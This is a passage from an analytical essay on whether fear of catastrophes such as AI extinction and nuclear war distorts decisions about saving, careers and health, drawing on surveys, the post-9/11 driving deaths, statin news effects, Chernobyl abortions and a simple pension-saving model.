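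Slemrod reports that Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey (1985) had earlier compared several advanced countries and found no consistent relationship between national saving and fear of war. In a survey of individual Americans, however, they found that among people who saved at all, the more fearful saved less. They considered the individual data better suited to the question.

### Surveys of individual savers

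Russett and Slemrod then worked together on *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, which used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. Comparing people within one country removes differences in banking, pensions and translation. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be savers. They also tended to have increased their saving less, or cut it more, and to plan to save less relative to what they were already saving. These relationships held after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

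The result on changes is the most persuasive because a lasting trait explains it less easily. Impatience or gloom might lead a person both to save less than her neighbour all her life and to expect war, but it would not so easily explain a fall in her saving. A recent misfortune could still explain both the fall and her fear of war. The American economy went into recession in July 1990 and Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, so by October people had new reasons to worry about both money and war.

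Together, the nuclear studies make it reasonable to believe that fearful people saved somewhat less, but they give little reason to think fear lowered a whole country's saving rate by several percentage points.

### Beliefs about one's own death

Fear of an early death should affect saving in much the same way as fear of extinction, but it is easier to study because researchers can compare people's beliefs with mortality tables. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, found that young people underestimate their chance of surviving and old people overestimate it. In an example from the working-paper version, a 28-year-old man thinks he has a 92.8% chance of living another five years, when the true figure is 99.4%. He therefore puts his chance of dying at 7.2% instead of 0.6%, which is 12 times the true figure. A 68-year-old with a 71.4% chance of reaching 78 believes it is 82.4%.

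Heimer and colleagues put people's mistaken beliefs about their own survival into a standard model of how people spread their spending over a lifetime. In the model, young people saved 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs, and retired people ran down their savings 27% more slowly. The model matched real spending much better with the mistaken beliefs than with true mortality rates. People's errors about their own survival were also correlated with how they actually saved.

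The 28-year-old overestimates his risk of death by roughly 1.4 percentage points a year. That is about as large as the risk in many AI forecasts, and slightly more than the 1% a year implied by Evan Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction. If the model is right, a young person who believed Hubinger's estimate could plausibly save a good deal less. The reaction might be stronger than for an ordinary early death, because a parent who expects to die young can still save for her children, but extinction would leave nobody to inherit.

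But the 26% comes from the model, and nobody observed young people saving more after learning their true chances. The survey answers may also exaggerate how much young people underestimate those chances. If 92.8% is an average, it could result from 87 people in 100 knowing the right figure and 13 writing 50% to mean they had no idea. People who write 50% for that reason may be less comfortable with numbers, which could itself explain why they save less.

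According to the working paper, people hold these mistaken beliefs because they give too much weight to causes of death that stand out. News coverage might help make these causes stand out, but the evidence that it distorts people's judgements about them has replicated poorly.

### What interest rates can reveal

If many people expected AI to kill everyone soon, they would save less and borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) can therefore be used to infer investors' expectations. Expecting very rapid growth, which Chow and colleagues define as more than 30% a year for the world economy, would also raise the rate, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason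 to save now.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a January 2023 forum post, noting that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They reasoned that either investors did not expect advanced AI for decades or the markets were badly wrong. Both possibilities count against the idea that fear of AI was reducing saving across the economy at the time.

More moderate beliefs are much harder to detect in interest rates. Belief in a 1% yearly chance of extinction would add only about one percentage point to the rate, and rates move by that much for many reasons. Long-term real rates in the United States were about a point higher in 2025 than in January 2023. This is the rise we would expect if Hubinger's estimate had become widely accepted, but heavy government borrowing could also have caused it.

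Even a much larger rise in interest rates would not prove that people were afraid, because hope of rapid growth also pushes rates up, and competition for wealth could too. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people expect AI to replace human workers and to benefit households according to the wealth they hold when it arrives. Competition for that wealth raises one-year interest rates in the model to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Rates rise even though people are trying to build up wealth for the future, not giving up on saving out of fear.

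Interest rates also depend on the total amount of money saved rather than the number of people saving, so they can stay normal while fear changes many people's lives. If a million worried workers each stopped saving $1,000 a year, annual saving would fall by $1 billion, far too little to notice in a bond market worth tens of trillions.

### People who stopped saving, left university or planned shelters

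Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-documented case of someone who has stopped saving because of AI. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares still has the retirement account he opened at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left.

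Soares's case supports the third premise, that beliefs about catastrophe change decisions, but it is little evidence for the second, that the coverage produces those beliefs. He stopped contributing around 2016, years before extinction by AI became a regular news story. He had joined the institute in 2014 to work on the problem full time, and he is now one of the main sources of the warnings that other people read. Journalists can easily find people like him because giving interviews about their beliefs is part of their job.

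Stories about students leaving university have the same bias. In August 2025, *Forbes* reported that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), partly because she feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so she had not given up on the future and may have thought she could do more to protect it outside university.

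Building a shelter is a kind of saving, since the owner pays now in the hope of surviving later, but shelters are even weaker evidence. According to Fortune (2025), Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told colleagues in 2023 that the company would "definitely" build a bunker before it released AI with human-level abilities. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection. He was therefore planning for a conflict between people, and there is no sign that anyone built the bunker. Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* relays a BBC report that AI has made some rich technology executives more anxious about collapse. But The Billfold's *Prepping For The Apocalypse When You Have a Lot of Money* (2017) described Silicon Valley billionaires preparing for collapse nearly six years before ChatGPT, partly because they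 feared a public backlash against them.

None of these reports can show how common such decisions are, because reporters don't write about people who carry on as before. About 70 million Americans pay into a 401(k). If only one in 100,000 of them stopped because of AI, reporters would still have 700 people to interview.

Giving up saving may be unusual even among people who take the danger seriously. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (November 2026), Annapurna asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect advanced AI soon, whether they had done so. Both people who replied argued against it. One was trying to be more careful with money, and pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. Two replies can't outweigh Tobes's report of a workplace where nobody paid into a pension, but they show that the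 same fear can lead people to opposite decisions.

In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, Varghese (2026) responds to Elon Musk's prediction of abundance by arguing that what happens to a person's pay and largest bills matters more than cheaper services. Some AI researchers worry less about death or falling behind on bills than about a "permanent underclass" of people without wealth once machines do the work. Qureshi describes an interview in which a wish to escape that underclass came up as one of their motives for building advanced AI.

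A useful survey would have to ask separately about extinction, abundance and unemployment. Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample about all three and then recorded how much they saved, as Russett and Slemrod did for nuclear war. A survey of degree choice would need the same separate questions. A student who switches from translation to nursing is probably worried about her job prospects, since her choice of subject wouldn't matter if humanity went extinct.

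### Young mathematicians in autumn 2026

The clearest recent case of AI changing people's career plans is in mathematics. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. When asked whether their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the past couple of months, 69.9% said it had gone down.

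These people were reacting to real events. An AI system disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, OpenAI announced ten AI-generated advances in August, and in September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Almost all the responses came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 further problems. The first premise, that the coverage overstates the danger, is therefore false for a student who read about these results and concluded that her future job had become less secure.

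Advice to young mathematicians changed as the results came in. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), a doctoral student told others in March not to worry too much, but warned that this advice might soon be out of date. By August, leading mathematicians were meeting at OpenAI's offices to discuss what would be left for people to do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026). In October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both of MIT's mathematics department, argued in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematicians would not become obsolete, but that mathematics could no longer be practised in the old way even if AI stopped improving that day. Calm, well-informed people had also changed their minds about the profession, so a young researcher who did the same was not necessarily anxious.

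*The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians*, a February 2026 post on the theoretical computer science blog *Computational Complexity*, includes a letter from an aspiring researcher who feared that AI would soon make scientists useless and had many doubts about which decisions to make. This worry was already interfering with the writer's choice of career several months before AI solved the problems that alarmed the profession. Events since then have made the worry look more reasonable, but they don't show that it helped the writer decide well.

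In the free-text answers that Brandenberger and colleagues published, respondents gave several reasons for leaving that involve neither exaggerated news nor anxiety. One might prefer to leave because they did not enjoy mathematics done mostly with AI. Others expected universities to cut funding or hire fewer people. One was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became worried enough about existential risk and thought they could make a difference. Another thought it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand for mathematicians. Some described something closer to distress, including one who found it difficult to do research or attend seminars when none of the work seemed likely to matter.

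The 69.9% also counts everyone whose estimated probability of staying fell by any amount, rather than people who decided to leave. A student who went from 90% to 89% counts the same as one who went from 90% to 10%. The probability can fall because a person wants to leave or because she expects nobody to hire her. One respondent who thought AI would probably force them out of mathematics eventually was planning to carry on for now. Radar Digital's headline, *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), presents these changed forecasts as reconsidered decisions, which Brandenberger and colleagues asked about in a different question. They warn that the survey was informal. It spread through departmental email lists and group chats, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to fill it in.

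To separate the effect of anxiety from the effect of the news, researchers could ask each mathematician how many academic jobs they expect there to be in five years and how much they expect AI to do by then, and give them a standard anxiety questionnaire. If anxious and calm mathematicians with the same expectations were equally likely to leave, anxiety would have little effect on the decision. If the anxious ones left more often, anxiety might be influencing it. The researchers would then need to follow both groups for several years to find out who left and whether they were glad they had.

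## What counts as a distorted decision

The fourth premise, that the changed decisions are worse, requires a standard that doesn't depend on how the decisions turn out. A mathematician who leaves the profession in 2026 because of a false report may be glad of it in 2031 because she happens to like her new job, but that wouldn't show that she decided well.

A decision is distorted if it differs from the one the person would have made with well-founded beliefs and proportionate feelings. Beliefs are well-founded if the evidence available at the time supports them, even if they later turn out to be false. The comparison holds the person's goals, tastes and circumstances fixed.

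A decision can be distorted even when the person reasons well. A patient who stops taking a medicine because her doctor wrongly told her it was dangerous is reasoning well, but with better information she would have kept taking it. People who worry too little can also make distorted decisions. If someone plans as though a real danger did not exist, an alarming article could improve their decision.

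### Disapproval, bad luck and changed values

Suppose a 28-year-old lawyer reads about the risk of human extinction from AI, resigns and becomes a gardener. If she had wanted to leave for years and would also have left after reading a careful account of the risk, she decided well by her own goals. Her parents' belief that she has thrown away her career isn't evidence that her decision was distorted.

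A bad result does not prove that the decision was bad. A saver who pays into a pension for 20 years and dies at 50 still made a reasonable choice. A bad decision can also turn out well, as when someone sells her house in a panic about nuclear war and ends up better off because prices then fall for unrelated reasons.

A change of values is harder to distinguish from distortion. The article might have made the lawyer realise that she cares more about how she spends her days than about her salary. One test is to imagine that she learns the next morning that the risk is negligible. If she would still want to be a gardener, her values have changed, but if she would ask for her old job back, her belief about the risk was driving the decision. Researchers could run a version of this test by correcting people's beliefs and seeing whether they return to their earlier plans, although people also stick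 to new plans out of pride or because they have already told their friends.

The best evidence that alarm can lead people to make harmful decisions comes from three scares in which researchers tried to estimate the harm across a whole population. Nobody seems to have done this for long-run risks.

### Driving instead of flying after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suggested that some of them drove instead and died on the road. According to *It's the Mundane Stuff That Kills*, the article covered only the last three months of 2001, which had about 350 more traffic deaths than the average for those months in the previous five years.

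*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the count to a full year. Airline passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Before the attacks, Americans were driving 0.9% more than in the previous year. That increase grew to about 3% in the 12 months after them, then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys, the increase reached 5.2% in the last three months of 2001.

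Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in each month with the average for the same month in 1996–2000, and allowed for a slight rise earlier in 2001. The 12 months from October 2001 had 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

For someone whose only aim was to stay alive, driving a long way instead of flying was a bad choice. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that 12 miles of driving is about as likely to kill a person as one nonstop flight, so a 1,000-mile drive is as dangerous as about 83 flights. Further hijackings were possible in October 2001, but the drive would have been safer only if flying had become more than 80 times as dangerous. The decision to drive was therefore distorted even for the great majority who arrived safely, though it may not have been for people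 who drove to avoid the new queues at airport security.

The weakest step is the link between the avoided flights and the deaths, because nobody recorded how many of the people who died would otherwise have flown. The critique *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* raises this kind of objection. The ecological fallacy means drawing conclusions about individuals from population totals.

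The totals also fit the explanation only loosely. Driving grew about two percentage points faster than before the attacks, but fatal crashes were about 4% above the expected number. To account for that, the extra miles would have to be about twice as deadly as ordinary ones, although interstates are among the safest roads. People avoided flying most in autumn 2001, yet the surplus of fatal crashes was larger later, rising from about 106 a month that autumn to 132 a month from January to September 2002.

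Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, adjusted for time trends, weather and road conditions. They estimated 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001, a weaker effect later, and a total of up to 2,300. Another version of the paper gives 344 a month and a total of about 2,170. The totals are not very far from Gigerenzer's, but the monthly figures for late 2001 are about three times as high as his. This is a problem because the timing of the deaths is a large part of the evidence that fear of flying caused them.

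A similar scare in Spain had no such toll. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards then travelled less by train but did not die in greater numbers on the roads, according to *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*. Gigerenzer adds that the drop in train travel lasted only two months and that road traffic fell as well. Avoiding a frightening risk costs lives only if people switch to something more dangerous. (Some Spaniards may have missed journeys they wanted to make, but a count of road deaths can't show that.)

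### Stopping statins after negative news

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and the risk of heart attacks. They are a better test of the complaint about coverage because researchers have linked news stories to people's decisions to stop taking statins.

Nielsen and Nordestgaard (2015), in *Negative statin-related news stories decrease statin persistence and increase myocardial infarction*, followed 674,900 Danes aged 40 or older who started taking statins between 1995 and 2010. They found 1,931 news stories that mentioned the drugs, graded 110 as negative, and estimated each patient's exposure from audience size and region. About 14% of patients stopped early, meaning they did not collect a second prescription within six months. Each negative story with nationwide reach was associated with 9% higher odds of stopping early, or roughly one more patient in 100. Positive stories were associated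 with 8% lower odds.

Over ten years, 9.9% of the patients who stopped early had a heart attack, compared with 8.0% of similar patients who continued. Nielsen and Nordestgaard attributed 1.3% of early stopping to negative news stories, or about 1,200 of the 91,551 people who stopped. That is a much smaller share than readers might expect from the paper's title. Even if stopping caused the whole difference in heart attacks, those 1,200 people would have had only about 23 extra heart attacks in ten years.

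The least certain part is whether stopping statins caused the difference. People who take their pills as prescribed may also eat better and drive more carefully, which doctors call the healthy adherer effect. The patients who stopped early seemed somewhat more likely to die in traffic accidents, which statins can't prevent, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Keith Neal, an epidemiologist at the University of Nottingham, told the Science Media Centre that the study was good evidence that statins prevent heart attacks and early death. Neal thought the only other explanation was that people already likely to die stop taking statins more often.

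Nielsen and Nordestgaard had data on what the media published, but not on what any patient read. They also graded stories by whether they were negative, without assessing their accuracy, and a patient who stops treatment because of an accurate warning may be deciding well.

A British episode is clearer on both points. In October 2013, two controversial articles set off a public argument about the risks of statins. *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* found that patients taking the drugs to prevent a first heart attack or stroke then became 11% more likely to stop, and those who already had cardiovascular disease became 12% more likely to stop. That amounted to more than 200,000 people in six months. The rise was temporary and followed a sudden burst of coverage, so a slow change in attitudes is an unlikely explanation.

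Some of the claims behind the British controversy were also misleading. They suggested that statins cause side effects in about a fifth of patients, but *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, a review of randomised trials, finds little good evidence for most of the side effects on the drugs' labels. It also reports that the interruption in treatment could have caused about 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events, depending on how many people went back to their pills. This case combined misleading coverage, a change in behaviour and probable harm to health, but nobody appears to have measured how frightened the patients were.

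Not all of the 200,000 decided badly. A healthy 50-year-old who hates taking pills might know exactly how much a statin would reduce her risk and decide it isn't worth it. In Denmark, patients with cardiovascular disease, who had the most to lose, had 27% lower odds of stopping than those without it.

People who stop taking statins because their muscles ache are harder to classify. *Statin Therapy and Cardiovascular Prevention* cites trials in which many of the symptoms that patients blamed on statins seemed to be nocebo effects, which are caused by expecting a treatment to do harm. The pain is real, and stopping may relieve it. But a patient with well-founded beliefs might never have had the pain, or a reason to stop.

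### Pregnancies in Greece after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. In *The victims of chernobyl in Greece*, Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues (1987) estimated that Greek women ended 23% of early pregnancies, about 2,500 in total, because they were afraid that radiation had harmed the fetus. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Psychological Effects* (2013), the radiation dose in Greece was below 1 millisievert. In Hungary, the authorities allowed abortion on these grounds only if the fetus had received more than 100 millisieverts.

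If a woman wanted a child and ended her pregnancy only because she thought the fetus was damaged, her decision is the clearest example of distortion in the three cases. Her goal did not change, and accurate information about the dose would have led her to continue. She may have had no way to get that information in May 1986, so the decision can be distorted without being her fault.

The number of such women is much less certain. It is estimated from a sharp drop in births in January 1987, not from a count of abortions, and births can fall for other reasons. *Reduction in live births in Japan* lists drops in early 1987 in Greece, Italy, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Hungary. But *Increase in Induced Abortions in Europe*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, shows no rise in abortions in Sweden, Norway or Hungary, so couples there had probably put off conceiving. Most of the missing births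 in Italy also seem to have been postponed. Births there fell by 7.2% in February 1987 but rose by 4.8% in April to June, and the total for the half-year was almost exactly as expected.

But postponement can't explain the whole drop in Greek births, because most babies due in January 1987 had been conceived by early May, before many couples could have reacted to the accident.

Melikhova (2013), in *Changes in Induced Abortion Statistics in 1986 are not Attributable*, argues that fear of Chernobyl did not noticeably increase abortions anywhere. Of 15 European countries, only Greece and Slovakia had a significant rise in 1986, and both legalised abortion that year. Legalisation can raise the recorded number of abortions without changing the actual number, because doctors no longer have to hide the abortions they perform.

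This is a good objection to using Greek abortion records, but not to an estimate based on births. The Greek law also took effect only in July, about two months after the supposed abortions. Melikhova's results for Belarus and Ukraine are stronger evidence against the general idea. Abortions did not rise significantly in either country, although both were far more contaminated than Greece. Soviet secrecy may have kept many women there from learning of the danger in time.

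Induced abortions rose slightly in Denmark. *Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) reports that the increase was largest in the regions where radiation had risen most, even though the dose was too low to add any noticeable risk of birth defects. Some women in Denmark and Greece therefore probably ended wanted pregnancies out of unfounded fear, but the true Greek figure could be far from 23%.

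### Why nobody can count the cost for long-run risks

Researchers could attempt these estimates because they knew how many crashes, heart attacks and births to expect in a normal year. The results also came quickly, within about a year for flying and Chernobyl and within ten years for most of the statin study. With flying and statins, people had swapped a small risk for a larger one of the same kind, so comparing deaths or heart attacks was enough to show that they had chosen badly.

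Extinction by AI has no past rate to compare a person's fear with. If a saver stops paying into a pension at 30 because of that fear, she won't feel the full cost until she is about 65. She is also giving up later income for money to spend now, rather than exchanging one risk of death for another, so an observer can't tell whether she chose badly without knowing how much she values income at each age.

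Asking people later whether they regret the decision would give a biased answer, because only survivors can be asked. Suppose there really is a 31% chance that a catastrophe kills everyone before the saver turns 65. If it happens, no one will be left to interview. If it doesn't, a researcher who interviews her will probably find that she wishes she had saved. Measuring regret would therefore make the decision to stop saving look like a mistake, just as fire insurance looks like a waste of money if one asks only people whose houses never burned down.

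The three scares are also weak evidence of how often alarm causes harm. Researchers looked for hidden harm where they had reason to expect it, and an episode without harm, like the one in Spain, attracts less attention.

For long-run risks, it is easier to check whether a decision follows from the person's own beliefs and goals than whether it fits the true size of the risk. A decision that doesn't follow from them counts as distorted, even if nobody knows how large the risk is.

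### How much a 10% risk should change a pension

A 30-year-old might believe there is a 10% chance of a fatal catastrophe in the next ten years. Spread evenly, that is a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year, so her chance of surviving each year is 0.9895. If the rate stays the same until she is 65, her chance of surviving all 35 years is 0.9895³⁵, or about 69%.

A simple model can then show how much she should save. It divides her life into two equal periods, work and retirement. She earns one unit of income while working and nothing afterwards, and her savings earn no interest. If she saves a share s of her income, she can spend 1 − s while working and s in retirement if she lives that long.

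The model assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of her spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. An extra $1,000 therefore matters more to her when she has little. It also assumes no other discounting, so she cares less about retirement only to the extent that she may not live to see it. If S is her chance of being alive to spend the money, her expected satisfaction is:

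ln(1 − s) + S × ln(s)

She should keep saving until one more dollar saved would reduce her satisfaction now by as much as it is expected to add later. That happens when 1/(1 − s) = S/s, so s = S/(1 + S).

| Chance of being alive to spend the money | Share of income saved | Reduction compared with no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | None |
| 90% | 47% | 5% |
| 69% | 41% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |

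The 30-year-old should therefore save 41% instead of 50%. If she thinks the danger will end after ten years, her chance of survival is 90% and she should save 47%. A forecast for the next decade, such as Evan Hubinger's, isn't enough for her to choose between 41% and 47%.

Saving half of one's income sounds absurd because the model makes retirement as long and expensive as working life. If retirement counts for only one-ninth as much as working life, she should save 10% of her income with no risk and about 7% with a 69% chance of survival. This is a larger proportional cut, but she should still save most of what she would have saved without the risk.

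If she believes in a 10% risk, wants a comfortable old age and stops paying into her pension anyway, her decision is probably distorted. The mistake is in how she got from her belief to her decision, so more accurate news might not have prevented it. In Nate Soares's case, the dispute is about whether the belief is well-founded. At a 50% risk per decade, the chance of surviving 35 years is only 9%, and the model's recommended saving rate is 8% instead of 50%. Given his belief, paying nothing into a pension isn't far from that rate.

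Without a pension, the model never implies that she should stop saving, because logarithmic utility makes having nothing to spend in retirement infinitely bad. But most people in rich countries can expect a state pension. If hers pays 30% of her earnings, the formula becomes s = (S − 0.3)/(1 + S). She should then save 35% with no risk and 23% with a 69% chance of survival. She should stop saving once that chance falls to 30%, which corresponds to a risk of about 29% per decade. A 10% risk still doesn't justify stopping, but some of the estimates that Axios collected would.

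Employer contributions are another reason to keep paying in. If her employer matches her contributions, every $100 she withholds leaves her pension $200 smaller. Multiplying that by 0.69, to account for the chance that she never gets to use the money, still gives a loss of $138 before any investment growth. But a pension locks money away, so someone who wants to be able to reach it in a crisis, as Dan Hendrycks did, might sensibly save the same amount in an ordinary account.

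She can also change her mind as evidence comes in, which the model does not allow. Suppose she stops saving at 30 and starts again at 40. If investments return 4% a year after inflation, they will have grown by 48% over those ten years, so she would have to put in $148 to replace every $100 she missed at 30. If she keeps saving and the danger looks worse at 40, she can stop then, though she may not be able to withdraw what she has already saved.

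The model's largest omission is that it distinguishes only between being alive and being dead, while in some futures people survive but money is worth far less. If AI brings the abundance that Elon Musk predicts, her savings will hardly matter, which affects her decision in almost the same way as dying before she can spend them. If a third of the futures in which she survives are like that, her savings are useful in only 46% of all futures, and she should save 32%. A nuclear war might leave her alive with a worthless pension, in which case she would be better off having stored food than having spent more now.

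Her savings could also be worth far more to her. If she loses her job to AI at 45 and most income goes to people who own shares and land, she will have 20 fewer years to save and will need to live on her savings for 20 years longer. She should then save more than she would if she had never heard of AI. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably make opposite decisions about their pensions because they expect different things if humanity survives.

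## When anxiety about the future is rational

Whether a decision is distorted depends partly on whether the person's feelings are proportionate, which is harder to work out than a savings rate. Suppose the pension saver reads the extinction warnings and sleeps badly for a month, and a friend tells her she is being irrational. He might mean that the evidence for the danger is poor, that the danger is real but her fear is too strong for it, or that her fear matches the danger but does her no good. She could answer any one of these criticisms without answering the other two.

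### Fitting emotions

An emotion is fitting if it represents its object correctly. Fear fits something dangerous, and envy fits a rival who has something good that the envious person lacks. In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued that an emotion can be fitting even when it is wrong or unwise to feel it. A cruel joke may be funny, for example, so amusement fits it even if laughing would be wrong. They used the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

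People can make the same mistake with self-interest. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz imagines a billionaire who promises someone $1,000 for not being amused by a very funny joke. The money is a good reason to avoid amusement, but it doesn't make the joke less funny. Similarly, the saver's lost sleep may be a good reason to calm down, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguished an emotion's shape from its size. Terror of a harmless insect has the wrong shape, because the insect isn't dangerous. Anxiety has the wrong size if it is too strong or too weak for the danger. In Fritz's example, a man learns of a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and feels only the twinge of anxiety he might feel when his niece is about to stub her toe.

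Public arguments about climate change often confuse whether an emotion fits the situation with whether it is useful. *How to Feel About Climate Change* discusses the activist Greta Thunberg, who told the World Economic Forum in 2019 "I want you to panic", and Donald Trump, who later tweeted that she should work on her "Anger Management problem". Even if her anger was bad for her, that has no bearing on whether governments were neglecting a real danger. Similarly, Thunberg wanted people to panic so that they would act, but even if panic did make them act, that wouldn't show that it fits the danger.

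### What anxiety is for

In *The Anxious Mind*, Kurth (2018) describes anxiety as a response to "problematic uncertainty", meaning a possible threat or a hard choice whose outcome is still open. The unpleasant feeling works as an alarm that makes people more cautious and prompts them to gather information and think again. Kurth's example is the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, who decides when to stop cutting away a tumour partly by noticing his anxiety rising. Kurth accepts that anxiety can also paralyse people, and cites a review that found it mostly harms performance when people are being tested.

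In *Eco-anxiety*, Kurth and Pihkala (2022) cite experiments with news stories that challenged people's views on subjects such as immigration. Those who became anxious looked for more information than those who became angry, and did so with a more open mind. If stories about extinction have the same effect, an anxious reader might discover for herself that a story was exaggerated.

She might also keep searching long after she has stopped learning anything. *Raised By a Doomer* (2026), a reader's essay published by Tangle, describes six months of AI warnings on social media. Scrolling left the writer anxious and afraid, but they accepted this as "the price of staying informed". On Kurth's account, accepting it is reasonable only while the scrolling still teaches them something they could use.

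Fritz thinks people could never feel all the anxiety that fits their situation. Some anxiety would clearly fit if someone were entered against her will in a lottery with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing her most prized possessions and spending three months in solitary confinement. It would still fit if the chance were 1 in 100,000. But everyone faces countless bad possibilities at least that likely, such as cancer, war and unemployment. Fritz concludes that the anxiety that fits a person's situation nearly always conflicts with the anxiety it is sensible to feel, because anyone who felt all the anxiety that fits would be miserable.

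If Fritz is right, showing that anxiety about nuclear war or AI is fitting doesn't settle how much of it a person should try to feel. One possible answer is that fitting anxiety fades with time, as grief may. Fritz objects that someone waiting all day for the result of a relative's operation can fittingly be more anxious just before midnight, when the result is due, than at noon. That seems right for an operation, but a risk spread over decades has no such moment, so it is more plausible that anxiety about it may fittingly fade while the danger remains.

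### Whether the belief is well supported

Fritz assesses a person's anxiety against her evidence, not against facts she can't know. If a reliable newspaper prints an inflated estimate and she has no reason to doubt it, her anxiety can fit her evidence even though the danger is smaller than she thinks. Her mistake is the newspaper's fault, and it would be unfair to call her irrational.

Many people reject such beliefs altogether because predictions of doom have always failed. Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, gives this argument some weight, because people enjoy apocalyptic stories and may find predictions of doom more attractive than they should. In a 2012 international Ipsos poll, 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, as the date of the apocalypse. Few of them seem to have acted on this belief, for example by taking out large loans they expected never to repay.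 Levy thinks that climate scientists are different, because their evidence has to meet a high standard and they act as if they believe their own predictions, for example by deciding not to have children. In 2024, Levy thought it was probably too soon to say the same of experts who predict doom from AI.

The record of failed predictions is weak evidence about extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct one. It is better evidence about disasters that leave survivors, such as the mass starvation that Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb*. Acting on a belief shows only that a person is sincere. Harold Camping's followers turned down $500 because they wrongly expected the Rapture.

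### When vividness crowds out probability

The argument that people are too anxious about unlikely catastrophes begins with the claim that a vivid outcome makes them ignore its probability. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, supports this with an experiment that asked people how much they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. When the question described the cancer in gruesome detail, people typically offered the same amount to remove one risk as to remove another ten times as large.

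Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, found a similar pattern when they asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. The table gives the median answers.

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People took account of the probability of losing money but almost ignored the probability of getting a shock. By a simple calculation, a person who would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one.

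Another of the paper's experiments did not replicate. Most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star if they were certain to get what they chose, but preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of either. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, a large replication in 2018 found a small difference in the opposite direction. That replication did not repeat the shock experiment, and people who gambled with unpleasant smells instead of money also paid less attention to probability. So the effect is probably real in some settings, but less general than its fame suggests. Some of it may also arise because small probabilities are hard to judge without anything to compare them with, even for calm people.

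People's feelings about a risk can differ from their own judgement of it. A nervous flyer may know that the flight is safer than the drive to the airport and still be terrified only on the plane. George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and colleagues (2001) called this "risk as feelings". They distinguished the emotions people expect to have later, such as regret after a loss, from those they have while deciding. The latter depend heavily on how vivid and close the outcome seems, and when they conflict with a person's judgement, they often determine what she does.

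In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) write that most high-consequence events "have tiny probabilities", so people who focus on the outcome exaggerate the benefits of precautions and overreact. This describes the Americans who drove long distances after September 2001 quite well.

That last step is the weakest for long-run risks, because people disagree about whether the probability is tiny. The step about feelings also predicts too much fear in some readers and too little in others. If people respond to what is vivid and close, they should feel too little fear of a danger that is abstract and decades away. Weber argued in 2006 that this was why global warming did not yet scare people. Fiske found that Americans' images of nuclear war contained about twice as much abstract as concrete material, and more about ruined buildings than about injured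 people.

### How low the bar for concern should be

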